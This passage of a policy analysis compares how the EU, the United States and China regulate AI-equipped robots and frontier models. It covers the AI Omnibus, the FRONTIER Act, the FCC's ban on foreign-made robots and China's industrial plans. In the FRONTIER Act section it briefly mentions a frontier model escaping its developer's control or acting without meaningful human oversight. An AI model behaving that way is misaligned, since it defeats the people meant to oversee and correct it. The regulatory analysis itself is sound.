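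Many governments wanted clearer rules but did not necessarily want to move machinery out of Section A. According to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*, ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlapped with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines. But Spain also signed *Simplification Without Deregulation*, a joint paper with Denmark and Slovenia that opposed moving product laws from Section A to Section B.

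The three governments argued that Sections A and B reflect different kinds of supervision. A public authority has to authorise an aircraft before it goes into service. Makers of most Section A products instead show that their products meet technical standards, sometimes with a check by a private testing body, and remain legally responsible for them. Moving machinery to Section B would remove the AI Act's duties without adding the official approval that aircraft need.

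They also rejected the idea that two laws duplicate each other just because both aim at safety. Machinery law, for instance, doesn't specify how to handle training data. Technical standards for the AI Act would let a company in any sector prove compliance once, whereas separate rules for each sector would need separate standards. They warned that this could cause delay, and late standards were already one of the reasons the EU was amending the Act. They suggested a single application under both laws, joint guidelines, and standards that bridge the two.

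The European Parliament wanted to move all twelve product groups from Section A to Section B, but the member states refused. Talks collapsed in late April over industrial AI, as heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reported. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes how Merz lobbied other governments and the Commission directly. France and Italy came to support him, and on 7 May negotiators reached a deal that moved only machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the deal into law and entered into force on 27 July.

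Toys and medical devices stayed in Section A mainly because the member states would concede only one sector. The preamble to the new law justifies moving only machinery by citing "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" and rules that "might lead to overlaps". It doesn't explain what is specific about machinery, and makers of medical devices could say the same about their own sector. A better reason is that the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation already has some rules for machine learning. But it has no equivalent for much of the AI Act, which was a reason to extend it before moving machinery out rather than after.

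The sectors that stayed may still get some relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify AI Act requirements that can be limited because a sector's own law protects people at least as well. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties for all these products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

### What now governs an AI-equipped factory robot

Until 20 January 2027, a factory robot sold in the EU has to meet national laws based on the Machinery Directive of 2006. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms that the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on that date. The regulation covers both welding arms with fixed programs and robots that run on AI. For some machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, it requires an independent body to check compliance.

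Machinery can still count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act's usual duties for high-risk systems don't apply to it. EUROGIP, a French workplace-risk body, concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the Act. National governments may let manufacturers test high-risk AI machinery in real workplaces before sale, under national rules.

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain compared what the two laws require of a manufacturer. These are some of the largest gaps:

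| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing specific | Rules for the whole life of the data |
| Risk management | A general principle | Part of the company's quality management system |
| Monitoring after sale | A register of complaints | A monitoring system linked to quality management |
| Accidents and faults | Immediate corrective action | Procedures for reporting serious incidents |

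The Commission has to fill these gaps with a delegated act, a measure it adopts to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. The delegated act must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation and ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. It must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

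The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Either the European Parliament or the member states can block the delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about early April 2028, and manufacturers will want much more notice than that. By August 2026 the Commission had launched a proposal, according to an article in Social Europe by authors from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), but nobody yet knew exactly how each requirement would carry over.

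Two parts of the AI Act are missing from the list that the Commission has to copy. Article 25 requires suppliers of AI models and components to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the maker of a high-risk system. A small robot maker could have used this to get answers from a large AI company. It will still receive the documentation that developers of general-purpose models, except exempt open ones, must give their customers, but that documentation isn't written for a particular robot. Article 26 covers companies that use high-risk systems and, among other things, requires employers to tell workers before introducing one. A product law isn't an obvious place for that duty, and unions could reasonably press for it elsewhere, since EU law already has separate rules on how employers use work equipment.

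The household humanoid may not count as machinery. The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. If authorities classed the humanoid as an appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner, the delegated act wouldn't cover it. The AI Act might not impose high-risk duties on it either, because the Omnibus disregards outside checks that a product needs only for reasons such as radio interference. It is far from certain that authorities would class a heavy walking machine with vacuum cleaners, but if they did, a home robot used around children could be subject to fewer AI-specific duties than a fenced-off factory robot.

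### An emergency brake on a forklift

A Social Europe article by ETUC authors describes a hypothetical forklift with AI that detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to recognise the worker, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault, because there is no record.

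The brake is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. If machinery law also requires an outside body to check it, it counts as high-risk. Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer of a new forklift model would then have had to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2027. It would have needed training data suited to the places where forklifts work, which presumably means pictures of people half hidden by shelves or in poor light. It would also have had to measure how often the brake missed someone, tell buyers about its limits, and build in logs that could help investigators. The near miss probably wouldn't have counted as a serious incident, because nobody was hurt, but the manufacturer would still have had to monitor how the brake performed after sale.

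Under the new rules, a forklift sold in December 2026 must meet the safety requirements of the 2006 directive, which has no specific requirements for training data. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires some machine-learning control systems to record data about their safety decisions, so it may then be illegal for some new forklifts to keep no record at all, as in the ETUC story. Most of the other AI-specific duties should come with the delegated act in August 2028.

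All of this depends on whether the forklift's brake needs an outside check. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It isn't clear whether this includes a brake trained to recognise people during development and unchanged since. The machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives consider the phrase's meaning unsettled. If it covers only systems that keep learning after sale, the brake might not be high-risk, and neither the original AI Act nor the delegated act would then apply the stricter duties to it. This uncertainty predates the Omnibus and could matter more for the worker behind the boxes than the move from Section A to Section B.

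Several industry associations have asked the Commission to postpone the independent checks until at least 24 months after it explains what they cover. ETUC opposes any postponement. Manufacturers fairly object that they can't design a braking system around an undefined phrase. But the Commission could solve that by defining the phrase soon, and a postponement would leave manufacturers to assess their own AI safety systems in the meantime.

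### Whether workers lost protection

The ETUC authors call the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" and say the AI Act's duties no longer apply to machinery. This is a little misleading, because those duties had not begun to apply. Machinery, toys and medical devices each lost one year of coverage, from August 2027 to August 2028.

For toys and medical devices, the high-risk duties will start in August 2028 unless lawmakers change the AI Act again. For machinery, they will start only if the Commission finishes the delegated act and nobody blocks it. Until then, manufacturers can follow the technical standards for the AI Act, and under the Omnibus, those who do will count as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements. But standards only help a company meet a legal requirement, so a manufacturer that ignores them before the delegated act applies may not be breaking any rule about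 training data.

ETUC also worries that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude systems like the forklift's brake. The definition adopted in July covers both AI meant to protect people and AI whose failure would endanger them, so it doesn't exclude such systems. The concern is more plausible for later amendments, because the European Parliament came close to removing every sector.

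The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed by consumer groups, doctors, hospitals and representatives of the conformity assessment industry, called in April for the EU to preserve the Act's scope. Conformity assessment firms, such as Germany's TÜV companies, check products against legal requirements. These firms know a great deal about how machines fail, but they also have a financial interest in keeping checks mandatory, just as manufacturers have one in avoiding them.

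Manufacturers reply that they must still make safe machines and only avoid doing the same work twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, estimates the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. It also criticizes the overlapping rules that still apply to makers of medical devices, 95% of them small or growing companies.

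The complaint about duplication has some merit, because a manufacturer would have had to work out how two sets of requirements fit together. A single rulebook is also easier for machinery inspectors to enforce. But the AI Act already let manufacturers combine much of the paperwork, and it made its requirements part of the assessment under each product's own law. The association's figure is a maximum for duplicated costs and excludes the cost of meeting the AI requirements themselves. If the delegated act is consistent with the AI Act, a forklift maker will still have to pay for good training data, testing and logs. Large savings beyond the duplicated work would probably mean that some protection had been lost.

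### Model duties stayed in place

The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but did not change the duties of a company that supplies a general-purpose model to a robot maker. It also kept the presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. It changed only related matters, such as how the Commission approves the voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance.

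In the warehouse example, the AI company still has to document its model and, if the model is large enough, test it for systemic risks. The robot maker has to comply with machinery law. If the warehouse manager uses the robot's cameras to score how fast people work, that use can still be high-risk under the AI Act's employment rules, which apply from 2 December 2027. Machinery's move to Section B doesn't affect those rules.

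Different authorities also supervise models and machinery. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, normally, AI systems that a company builds on its own model. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes an exception for systems in products covered by Annex I, which still includes machinery. If one company trains a general-purpose model and puts it in its own factory robot, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the robot.

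## The United States: frontier developers and robots

The EU started from a single law for AI models and machines. The United States has no similar law and has developed its policies on frontier AI and on robots separately, though sometimes the same people are behind both. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is one example. He earned a master's degree in AI and then made his fortune in video games, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*.

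In February 2026 Obernolte introduced the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), a House bill to find ways for the United States to lead the world in robotics. In June he co-sponsored the GUARD Act, which The Washington Times (2026) describes as an attempt to block imports of Chinese robots. In July he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on an AI model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

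These positions are consistent if frontier models are a concern because of what they might do, and robots because of who makes them. None of the three bills has become law, and an American company still needs no federal permission to train or release a frontier model. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic equipment for sale, has already barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the American market.

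### Who counts as a frontier developer

The FRONTIER Act covers foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed to produce general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new model's abilities, intended uses and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of the model or a loss of control over it.

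Larger developers have more duties under the bill, which measures their size over the previous three years and includes their affiliates. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, that organisation could see unredacted records at any time.

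The verifier would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is much more permissive than the Statement on Superintelligence, because large enough benefits could justify a substantial risk.

A robotics company could qualify as a frontier developer, since the definitions contain no exemption for robots. A model that only drives cars probably wouldn't count as a foundation model, because developers can't adapt it to a wide range of tasks, but one that lets a household humanoid cook, clean and fold laundry might. The EU's indicator covers models that produce language, images or video. The FRONTIER Act doesn't name any type of output, so a model that produces a wide variety of movements might be general enough.

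The compute threshold would exclude most robot makers. A well-funded robotics company could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler estimate at about $70 million, but it would usually be cheaper to license a model and adapt it. It is unclear whether adapting a model would make the robot maker a frontier developer. The bill counts the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the robot maker adds 10^23. If it has to count both, the robot maker becomes a frontier developer after very little training of its own, whereas counting only its own work would put it at a thousandth of the threshold. The EU's one-third rule covers this situation, and Congress would do well to write a similar rule.

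California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reports that New York will require these companies to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days.

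The choice between revenue and spending matters in robotics because an old manufacturer may have large sales and a modest AI budget, while a start-up may have the opposite. The companies in this table are hypothetical, and each has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue | AI spending over three years | Heaviest duties in California and New York? | Large developer under the FRONTIER Act? |
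|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established robot maker | $3 billion a year | $300 million | Yes | No |
| Humanoid start-up | $20 million a year | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
| Robotics arm of a leading AI company | Includes the parent's | Includes the parent's | Yes | Yes |

Spending on AI seems the better proxy, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is more likely to be near the frontier than one that sells many welding arms.

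The new under secretary who would run the federal scheme could raise the compute threshold, which would keep the list short as computing gets cheaper. But the under secretary could not lower it, even though by Kaplan's figures most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below it.

### What a suspension would do to a robot

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of several ways, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

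A warehouse robot that crushes one worker's hand falls far below this threshold. If a frontier model controlled a fleet of humanoid robots that injured 60 people at once, the incident might meet it, because the listed conduct includes unsupervised acts that would be assault if a person committed them.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model's development, release or internal use after finding that such a risk was present or impending. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed after a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a hearing but couldn't go to court before a final order, except on constitutional grounds. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring ten years in prison.

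An order would extend to fine-tuned versions of the suspended model unless its terms excluded them. It would also cover new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a robot maker couldn't get around it by distilling a smaller copy afterwards, though a copy distilled before the order would not be covered.

The effect on robots already at work is less certain. If the warehouse robot depends on a model running on the AI company's servers, it would stop when the company shut the model off. If the robot carries its own fine-tuned copy, the order would apply to that copy, but would bind the robot maker only if the maker knew of the order and acted together with the AI company. The Secretary could avoid much of this trouble by limiting the order to particular uses, for example by barring a model from writing code for the public while still allowing its use in robots that pack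 boxes.

This power would be useful only if officials noticed the danger in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone reliably could, and a finding of imminent catastrophe is a demanding standard. Still, the bill goes well beyond what Congress has considered before. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, wrote that a bipartisan bill this good and serious would "have been a pipe dream" not long ago. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down models.

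For now, the federal government examines new frontier models only if their developers agree. Roll Call (2026) reported on 4 June that President Trump had signed an order a few days earlier to set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies, with a focus on cybersecurity. A company that declined a review could still release its model.

### Development for Congress, use for the states

Another way to divide AI policy is to let the federal government regulate how companies build models and let the states regulate how people use them. Obernolte and Trahan proposed this in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could still have regulated use and enforced their general laws on privacy, consumer protection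 and civil rights. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

The forklift from the previous section shows where this line would fall. A state could limit how fast a forklift drives near workers, or make the warehouse owner report every collision. It probably couldn't make the developer of the braking software train it on pictures of people half hidden by shelves, because that is a rule about building the model. Yet bad training data might cause an accident, and the warehouse owner can't retrain the model.

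Obernolte defends the freeze by arguing that nobody wants 50 sets of requirements for one product. That is a fair complaint about a chatbot sold everywhere. But DLA Piper (2026) describes the draft's new safety duties as applying to developers of frontier models, so for a small model in a forklift, Congress would have removed state rules without putting much in their place.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" to strike down state laws.

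Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which contains a narrower limit on state law. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

This part of the bill has no compute threshold, though, which creates a gap for robots. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys one. A robot maker that fine-tunes a small model is therefore a developer, although the bill gives it no federal duties. If a state required robot makers to report each time they lost control of a machine because its AI failed, the bill might block that law, and no federal agency would collect the reports under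 the FRONTIER Act. The state could still get some of this information by requiring reports from warehouses or from all machinery makers, because the bill preserves laws that don't single out AI developers.

Trahan has since proposed a change that would largely fix this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to a summary she released on 19 November, the change would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She hasn't published the full text. Judges or officials would still have to decide which law is more protective, which could be difficult when one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more companies.

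The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's. A Utah House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

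The tech industry also wants a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly AI would be adopted.

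Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won both chambers in the elections. From January, they will decide which AI bills advance, and bills that haven't passed by then will have to start again.

### The ban on new foreign-made mobile robots

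Five days after Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, foreign-made robots became subject to a much stricter rule, effective immediately. Most electronic devices need an FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC gives no new authorisations to equipment on its Covered List, which national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 27 July, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding about foreign-made robots. The next day, the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) put such robots on the list.

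The ban applies to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can keep selling models that already have an authorisation, and people can keep using the robots they own. The ban doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies, even though it is based on national security.

Steptoe, a law firm, sets out the definition in full. An "advanced robotic device" is a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

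- It can move on the ground, navigate or avoid obstacles.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- It has a wired or wireless network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction.
- It has software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation. This can be ordinary firmware or the weights of an AI model, and it can run on the robot or somewhere else.

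None of these conditions depends on how intelligent the machine is. A remote-controlled machine can qualify as easily as one that plans its own route, and Consumer Reports warns that the ban may cover toys that move. Bluetooth is fast enough to meet the speed requirement, but a robot with no network connection is outside the definition, even if its AI is highly capable.

According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are advanced robotic devices if they meet the definition. The dock counts toward the weight, so a light vacuum cleaner can cross the limit with its charging station.

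The definition excludes fixed industrial robots, connected road vehicles of any weight, trains, drones, underwater vehicles and medical devices, including powered wheelchairs. Some of these are restricted separately. The FCC had listed foreign drones in December 2025, and a Commerce Department rule covers connected vehicles from China and Russia.

The fenced welding arm is therefore exempt, even if it comes from China and sends data over the internet. The driverless taxi is also exempt, but the household humanoid is covered. A warehouse robot that picks items out of bins can be imported freely if the manufacturer bolts it to the floor, because it then counts as a fixed industrial robot, but it needs special approval if the manufacturer puts the same arm, with the same cameras and AI model, on wheels.

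### Which robots count as foreign

The FCC takes its test for foreign products from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

A robot assembled in Ohio from parts that cost $10,000 must contain more than $6,500 of American parts to count as domestic in 2028, so its foreign parts must cost less than $3,500. In 2029 the limit for foreign parts falls to $2,500. A robot with $3,000 of imported motors and batteries would therefore count as domestic in 2028 but foreign in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that parts from allies don't count as American, so German motors count as foreign just as Chinese ones do.

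The test depends on where the robot was made and what its parts cost, not on who designed it. An American factory could apparently install a Chinese AI model and still sell the robot as domestic, while a Chinese robot running a thoroughly tested American model would need special approval. The test is not meant to address the risks of advanced AI, and it is close to useless for that purpose. Sidley calls the listing the most consequential measure yet on AI hardware and contrasts it with federal policy on AI models, which has otherwise been deregulatory.

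### Hacked robots in the home

The agencies justified the ban by saying that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security, and that intruders could take over networked robots or use them to spy on people.

The agencies could cite real incidents. In early 2026 a security flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of foreign-made household robots worldwide, reportedly as many as 7,000. According to the agencies' finding, quoted in Deseret News (2026), this included access to "live camera feeds, microphone audio, and detailed maps of consumers' homes". In September 2025 an exploit that reportedly affected robots from the Chinese company Unitree let an attacker take over one machine and search for others nearby. The agencies feared a self-spreading "humanoid botnet". An April 2025 report also described a possible built-in backdoor in foreign robot dogs that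 gave remote access to the camera and full control of the robot.

This is good evidence that networked robots need better security, but weaker evidence for a test based on where they are made. A careless American manufacturer could leave the same flaw in its vacuum cleaner, and the FCC's listing wouldn't affect it. The listing also doesn't remove vulnerable models already on sale. A minimum security standard for every connected robot would deal with these incidents more directly.

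Supporters have a better argument about deliberate access. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*, Demaitre (2026) quotes robotics adviser Robert Little, who thinks the government acted against more than individual companies because the Chinese government has power over any company that operates in China. A security test might not catch a manufacturer that is honest today but gets an order from Beijing later. This justifies a ban on Chinese robots, but it doesn't explain why German and Japanese robots are treated the same way. The worry about supply explains that better, since imports from allies can run short too. In practice, according to Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026), the rule will probably hit China hardest.

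Without an exception, the ban would also have stopped manufacturers from sending security patches to existing robots, because FCC rules normally forbid changes to equipment on the Covered List. The FCC waived that rule on the same day for software updates that protect consumers, until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, so a manufacturer can't replace an insecure radio chip in an existing model.

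### Approval from the Department of War

A foreign manufacturer can still sell a new model if it applies by 1 January 2028 and gets conditional approval from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The application lists every part and its country of origin, the origin of the design and software, the company's owners and directors, and any suppliers it couldn't replace.

The company must also explain why it doesn't build the robot in the United States and present a plan, with dates, to start or expand production there. The plan has to give figures for investment, new jobs and square feet of factory space, and a company officer has to certify the application. The company then reports its progress every quarter. The department can withdraw an approval and refuse any further application, and its decisions are final.

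Some of this is a sensible security review, since where the software comes from and who the owners are bear directly on whether somebody could misuse the robot. But the process also considers how many Americans a company plans to hire, which has no direct bearing on misuse, and Sidley reasonably describes the process as industrial policy. A safe German robot with no American factory could have difficulty getting through the review, while a company with a generous investment plan has something to bargain with.

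An AI company doesn't have to file a comparable form to release a frontier model. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish its risk assessments but could release the model without waiting for approval.

### The case for a national robotics strategy

Robot makers want government support as well as restrictions on their competitors. In July 2026 the trade group AUVSI told a House subcommittee that restrictions should come with a national robotics commission, a national strategy and investment. In that testimony, Robbins (2026) asks for secure supplies of materials such as rare-earth magnets, domestic financing, government orders and training for workers. The administration's AI Action Plan had named robotics as an important technology in July 2025, but the industry was still asking for a national strategy a year later.

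Obernolte's robotics bill would begin with a study by an 18-member commission. Party leaders in Congress would choose twelve members and the president six, and the commission would deliver its final report within two years. The bill defines robotics broadly, to include fenced welding arms, machines that sense their surroundings and act on them, and remotely operated ground vehicles, whether or not they use AI. Senators Dave McCormick and John Hickenlooper introduced the Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) in June.

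The House bill requires the commission to study competitiveness, investment, supply chains, foreign policies and ways to recruit talent. It doesn't mention workplace injuries or the jobs that robots might replace, although the commission could study other matters it considers appropriate. Sanders, who wants to tax large companies that automate, would presumably choose different topics. Obernolte explained the bill in FedScoop by saying that the United States must "remain the global leader in robotics innovation".

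According to Demaitre, China accounts for over half of all industrial robots installed worldwide and for 80% to 90% of the humanoids that manufacturers have shipped so far. Supporters of the import ban see this as a reason to act before Chinese companies dominate the market, as they did with solar panels. Evan Beard, head of the New York robot maker Standard Bots, called the ban one of the strongest technology-security actions in modern American history. His company had lobbied for a similar measure and stands to gain from having fewer competitors.

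Congress may go further, particularly against China. The GUARD Act would require security agencies to review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries. Cleary (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill also targets humanoids from foreign adversaries. An earlier bill would close part of the gap the FCC left for federal purchases by barring agencies from buying humanoids from companies that supply the armed forces of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

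### Objections to the import ban

IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports that some critics regard the ban as more about protectionism than security. They have a good case, given the inclusion of allied countries and the questions about factory space. But a government can sincerely want both secure robots and a domestic robotics industry, so the more important objection is that the ban may fail to build that industry.

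Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant whom Demaitre interviewed, points out that after years of restrictions on the Chinese company DJI, the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones. The American company Skydio left that market in 2023. Robots also need parts that the ban does nothing to supply. China refines more than 90% of the rare earths that go into magnets and makes more than 90% of one important type of magnet, so it could retaliate by cutting off American robot makers. The rise to 75% domestic content would increase their dependence on parts that few American factories produce.

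Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis doubts that the ban will hurt Chinese companies much in the short run, because most of China's humanoid makers haven't entered the American market. He thinks the ban is more likely to hold back the American humanoid industry. Cheap Chinese robots have helped interest American customers, and some American companies had planned to manufacture in China themselves.

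Researchers may lose the most. Stieler expects the ban to cut start-ups and laboratories off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has also proposed lowering the number of foreign-made robots that can be imported for research and development from 4,000 to 40. AI research would remain legal, but a laboratory that trains robot models on data from a large fleet of cheap machines would have to buy American ones, if it could find and afford them, or collect less data.

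## China: promoting robots and supervising AI services

The Chinese government set out to build the industry that makes the cheap robots American laboratories may lose. Its national plans promote AI in factories, on farms and at home, while its binding AI rules deal mainly with services that interact with the public. Neither the plans nor the rules depend much on how capable a model is.

### Humanoids, "AI Plus" and the five-year plan

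In autumn 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidance on humanoid robots. Dang's *China says humanoid robots are new engine of growth* reports that the ministry wanted mass production by 2025 and world-class technology by 2027. According to *China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry also hoped for two or three humanoid makers with global influence by 2025. Electronics and car factories were early priorities, and Akin Gump's *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023) mentions plans for demonstration production lines.

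China now mass-produces humanoid robots, as the ministry wanted. More than 140 Chinese manufacturers released over 330 humanoid models in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that output exceeded 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and that officials expect over 100,000 for the year.

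Those figures don't show how many of the robots do useful work, and China's planners have worried about a glut. CNews' *Китай выпустил проект правил взаимодействия с антропоморфным ИИ* (2025) reports that in late November 2025 Li Chao, spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, warned that a bubble could form. She said more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar. She wanted better procedures for companies to enter and leave the market, and enough room for real research. Her concern was wasted money, and the government kept promoting the technology.

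The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued the broadest plan, "AI Plus", in August 2025. It sets targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Smart devices include robots, connected cars and phones. The plan doesn't define the rate as a share of people, companies or machines, so it will be hard to tell whether China has met the targets. It also promotes smart manufacturing equipment, farm robots, and AI agents for jobs that are dangerous or that employers can't fill. Officials are supposed to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs.

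More detailed plans followed. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls for 1,000 benchmark companies. *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), in CSET's translation, aims to produce more training data for industry and describes data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for AI that interacts with the physical world.

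China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives robots a central place. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents the industry worldwide, interprets the plan as shifting AI research towards embodied AI, which acts through a physical machine. According to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the government wants robots to be main drivers of economic growth. The IFR has an interest in emphasising that part of the plan, but thousands of regional and sectoral plans now have to follow the national one.

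### Three in five new factory robots

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). A year earlier the share was 54%. InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026) gives the federation's figures for the other large markets:

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
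|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Nearly 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |

China has roughly four times the population of the United States and installed about nine times as many robots. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, to between 430,000 and 520,000 robots a year, and attributes much of the demand to a shortage of workers.

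Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the robots, but their share fell from 57% to 55% because foreign suppliers grew faster. These figures count robots with and without AI, so they are weak evidence of whether embodied AI works.

### Which AI services need an assessment

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. According to AGORA's translation (2023), they apply to companies that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawful training data, keep prohibited content out of their services, label generated images and video, and handle complaints.

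A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures don't define the phrase, but a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people is an obvious example.

The measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found that the final version was also more tolerant of immature services than the draft of three months earlier, and put more emphasis on innovation.

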